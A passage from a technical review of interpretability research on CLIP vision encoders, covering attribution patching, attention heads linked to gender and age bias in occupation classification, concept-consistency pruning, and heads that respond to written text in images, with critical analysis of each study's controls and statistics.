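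Activation patching, the replace-and-rerun method described earlier for indirect effects, avoids both errors. But it takes a separate run for every component, and ViT-L/14 has nearly 100,000 neurons. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of replacing each component's activation $a$ with a reference value $a'$, using only one forward and one backward pass for all of them. It relies on the following approximation, where $f$ is the score:

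$$f(a')-f(a)\approx(a'-a)^{\top}\nabla_a f(a).$$

The gradient includes effects through later layers, but it describes only how the score responds to small changes around the current activation. Suppose the score is $2\max(0,a-3)$, where $a$ is the activation, and $a$ falls from 5 to 1. The score falls by 4, from 4 to 0, but the estimated change is (1 − 5) × 2 = −8. If the activation starts at 2, the gradient is 0, so the estimate misses that raising the activation to 5 would add 4 points. Attribution patching is therefore best for shortlisting candidates, which one can then patch exactly.

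Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, adapt this method to the features of sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP and argue that the logit lens is often unfaithful. They combine each feature's attribution with a measure of how well the images that activate it match the text being scored. A feature with a high attribution and a poor match may be a spurious cue. For example, a feature for written text might raise an image's score for an object that isn't there. Detecting such a cue requires both measures, one for the feature's effect on the score and one for what it responds to.

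### Heads that carry gender and age

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that make CLIP's guesses about people's jobs depend on gender or age. They used OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from the FACET benchmark. CLIP classified 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses.

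For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's output over the photographs and compared the average with text embeddings for the occupation and for six demographic groups. A head became a candidate if its average matched one demographic group clearly better than any other and also had some similarity to the occupation. A head whose output represents "woman" for every picture could qualify, as it could under the score that Su and colleagues use, though the mean ablation that follows should expose it.

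To measure bias, they used Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predictions have the same distribution for every group and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. For two genders,

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{g,k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}},$$

where $O_{gk}$ is the number of people of gender $g$ whom CLIP assigns to occupation $k$, $E_{gk}$ is the number expected if gender made no difference, and $N$ is the number of people. Among the doctors, CLIP's answers for the 180 men were about 67 doctors, 71 nurses and 42 others. For the 179 women they were 24, 140 and 15. These counts give $\chi^2\approx 56$ and $V\approx 0.39$, close to the published 0.399, which counts every occupation separately.

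The table shows the results over all occupations. The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones, in ten separate draws.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | V for gender | V for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 | – |
| Four random heads | 64.16% | 0.381 ± 0.002 | – |
| Three age heads | 64.50% | – | 0.222 |
| Three random heads | 63.87% | – | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

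The 0.381 can't be an average of the values for individual occupations, because only nurses and doctors exceed 0.3. It was probably calculated from all the predictions pooled. In that case, part of it reflects the actual jobs of the men and women in the photographs, and even a perfect classifier would not reach 0.

Yasser and colleagues also chose their two selection thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations on the same photographs and keeping the one that lowered V most without reducing accuracy. The random heads were not tuned this way. If the effects of random heads are normally distributed, the best of 2,400 independent draws would typically lie about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean. That would be 0.007 for gender, well below the 0.019 measured for the gender heads. For age it would be about 0.003, nearly the whole difference between the age heads and the random ones. So the gender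 result looks real, but tuning could explain most of the age result.

One gender head did most of the work. The table shows what happened to the doctors.

| Head ablated | V | Women classified as doctors | Women classified as nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| Layer 21, head 2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Layer 21, head 10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% |
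| Layer 22, head 14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% |

The same head accounted for about 90% of the reduction in bias among craftspeople, where CLIP had often classified women as sellers. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than remove it.

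Head 4 of layer 23 clearly affects how CLIP treats gender, but it doesn't carry only gender, because the method also selected it as an age head. Ablating the three age heads lowered V for gender by 0.015 and V for age by only 0.002. Among guards, the occupation with the most age bias, the same ablation raised V from 0.238 to 0.247.

Yasser and colleagues suggest that age is spread over more of the network, but they don't rule out a fault in how they rank heads. The guards provide little evidence either way. CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones, but there were only 29 older guards, so one photograph changes the second figure by 3.4 points.

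### The Concept Consistency Score

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tested in six CLIP models whether a head is more important to the model if its TextSpan descriptions all concern one concept. For each head in the last four layers, ChatGPT proposed a label based on the head's top five descriptions. The head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of those descriptions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet all classified as fitting the label. A score of 5 counts as high and 0 or 1 as low.

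One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions from each of three models and mostly agreed with the language models. This supports the scoring of the phrases but doesn't test whether they describe the head.

They then pruned heads by setting their attention weights to zero. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The numbers of heads were calculated from the published shares.

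| Model | High-scoring heads | Low-scoring heads | Original accuracy | Without high | Without low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 65.1% | 56.1% | 62.4% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 | 4 | 68.2% | 51.7% | 65.4% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 13 | 6 | 76.9% | 65.6% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 | 11 | 78.3% | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 21 | 3 | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.3% |

The last two columns exaggerate the difference because each model has more high-scoring heads than low-scoring ones. The last row compares 21 heads with 3. The loss per head is still larger for the high-scoring heads in all five models, but in the LAION version of ViT-B/16 it is only 0.9 points against 0.7. On CIFAR-10, removing that model's 6 low-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%, while removing its 13 high-scoring heads lowered it only to 78.9%.

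In a better control, Madasu and colleagues removed the same number of heads at random, excluding the high-scoring ones, in five separate draws. They report that this did much less damage than removing the high-scoring heads, especially in the smaller models. They don't describe matching the random heads by layer. They also zeroed the heads instead of mean-ablating them, which may exaggerate the damage.

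Pruning heads by label comes closer to testing whether a head carries its concept alone. In a ViT-B/16, removing the location heads lowered accuracy at recognising the country of a photograph from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The evidence is weak for objects. In a ViT-B/32, removing object heads lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.0%, while removing location or colour heads left it at 87.0% or 87.2%. The starting accuracy also doesn't match the paper's main CIFAR-10 results, which are below 76% for that size of model.

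The same heads seem to support both CLIP's accuracy and its social biases, which is the paradox in the title of Madasu and colleagues' paper. When they searched FairFace for occupations, pruning the high-scoring heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reduced the race skew from 64.6 to 55.6 and the gender skew from 40.2 to 38.2. But in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the race skew rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8. The published bias results don't include a comparison with pruning random heads. That comparison is needed because a search that returned portraits at random would show almost no skew, so any damage to the model might reduce it.

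### Heads that read written words

The best-tested heads are those that respond to writing. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues draw random directions in a head's 64-dimensional space and calculate how much attention to each patch strengthens the output along them. To turn this into one score, they paste text into pictures, average the positive values over the patches with text ($T$) and over the other patches ($O$), and compute

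$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{T}{T+O}.$$

If the text patches average 0.3 and the others 0.1, this normalised Text Attribution Score is 0.75. They average the score over 1,024 directions per head and many pictures, and by default select heads whose average is more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean. The calculation takes less than a minute for each of the five models they tested.

The same team's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* replaces the random directions with sparse features learned separately for each head. It also adds the Clarity Score, which needs no pasted text. The score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the pictures that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high, while a feature for writing scores low because a shop sign and a camera lens have little in common except their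 letters.

In the last fifth of the layers, heads with a high text score tend to have a low Clarity Score, as expected. This holds in all 29 of these layers across the five models. If the layers were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 500 million cases, but they aren't independent. The two scores also use the same sparse features, so they could share errors.

A stronger check is to suppress each head separately and measure how much CLIP's accuracy recovers on pictures with misleading text. The rank correlation between this recovery and the Clarity Score was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. For the text score, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.35.

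Both studies suppress the selected heads together by making the class token attend only to itself. The table shows the average accuracy of five OpenCLIP models at naming the object before and after this change. The first three datasets contain misleading text, and the last column gives accuracy on ordinary photographs after the change.

| How the heads were chosen | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary photographs |
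|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, text score | 55.1% → 71.7% | 51.3% → 78.7% | 54.8% → 74.7% | 81.0% |
| Sparse features, text score | 55.1% → 70.8% | 45.6% → 75.8% | 55.1% → 71.6% | 81.1% |
| Sparse features, Clarity Score | 55.1% → 69.9% | 45.6% → 82.4% | 55.1% → 70.9% | 80.5% |

The original models average 81.5% on the ordinary photographs. The two studies report different starting scores on Disentangling for the same models, so they must have evaluated it differently. Their gains are therefore a better comparison than their final scores. PAINT has only about 110 pictures, so a difference of a point or two on it means little. The random directions do about as well as the trained features, which suggests that these heads are easy to find.

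The second paper's abstract gives the loss on ordinary photographs as at most 1%, but the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large for a picture without text reduced this loss to 0.4 points, but it also gave less protection against misleading text.

*Label-Free Localization* also has an unusually thorough random control. For each model, it suppresses 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen using the Clarity Score. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on ImageNet pictures with added text.

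| Model | Chosen heads | Random heads, average | Best random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The chosen heads always outperform the random sets, but in ViT-bigG/14 the best random set comes within 0.2 points. The worst random set in that model lowered accuracy by 45.6 points, so a researcher who drew only one set could have concluded that the choice of heads made no difference or an enormous one. Some random sets probably help because they include heads that respond to writing. On ordinary photographs, random sets lower accuracy by between 3.9 and 11.6 points on average, so the chosen heads are also much less important for recognising objects than randomly selected ones.

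It is less clear whether these heads read words or only detect letters. Scrambled characters produced a similar ranking of heads to real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, even replacing the text with a blank border gave a ranking that predicted the effect of suppression fairly well, so some of the heads selected in that model may respond to borders in general.

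That shows only what the score can distinguish, and the heads can do more. When the pictures contained 100 different words, 69% of the text features in one late layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of the ten pictures that activated them most strongly, so at least some features distinguish one word from another. Neither study measures how much of its ability to read signs or labels CLIP loses when these heads are off, although *Label-Free Localization* acknowledges that there must be some loss.

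### When CLIP supplies the labels

Many of the methods in earlier sections use CLIP's own scores to decide what a picture contains. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that CLIP is prone to concept hallucination, meaning its scores indicate concepts absent from a picture or miss ones that are present. The paper's remedy, CHILI, separates the image embedding into contributions from different parts of the picture to find the pixels that belong to the concept.

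Here is an invented example of how such errors could mislabel a neuron that responds to ducks.

| Picture | Neuron's activation | Water present? | CLIP score, "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 9 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Duck on grass | 8 | No | 0.26 |
| Empty lake | 1 | Yes | 0.26 |
| Field | 0 | No | 0.18 |

The neuron's correlation with the presence of water is only 0.12, but its correlation with CLIP's water score is 0.77. A method such as CLIP-Dissect, which compares activations with CLIP's scores, could therefore label the neuron "water". More pictures of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, and neither would a test that used CLIP to check the label. The test needs labels from another source, such as human annotators or a dataset like Waterbirds, whose makers chose the background of each picture.

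The Clarity Score has a related weakness because it uses CLIP to measure how similar pictures are. When *Label-Free Localization* added text from a set of five words to the pictures, CLIP rated pictures with the same word as similar, so features for writing looked like features for objects. The rank correlation between the Clarity Score and the effect of suppressing a head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to 0 in ViT-H/14. Comparing the same pictures with DINOv2, which learned from images without text, gave correlations of 0.59 for ViT-B/16 and 0.28 for ViT-H/14.
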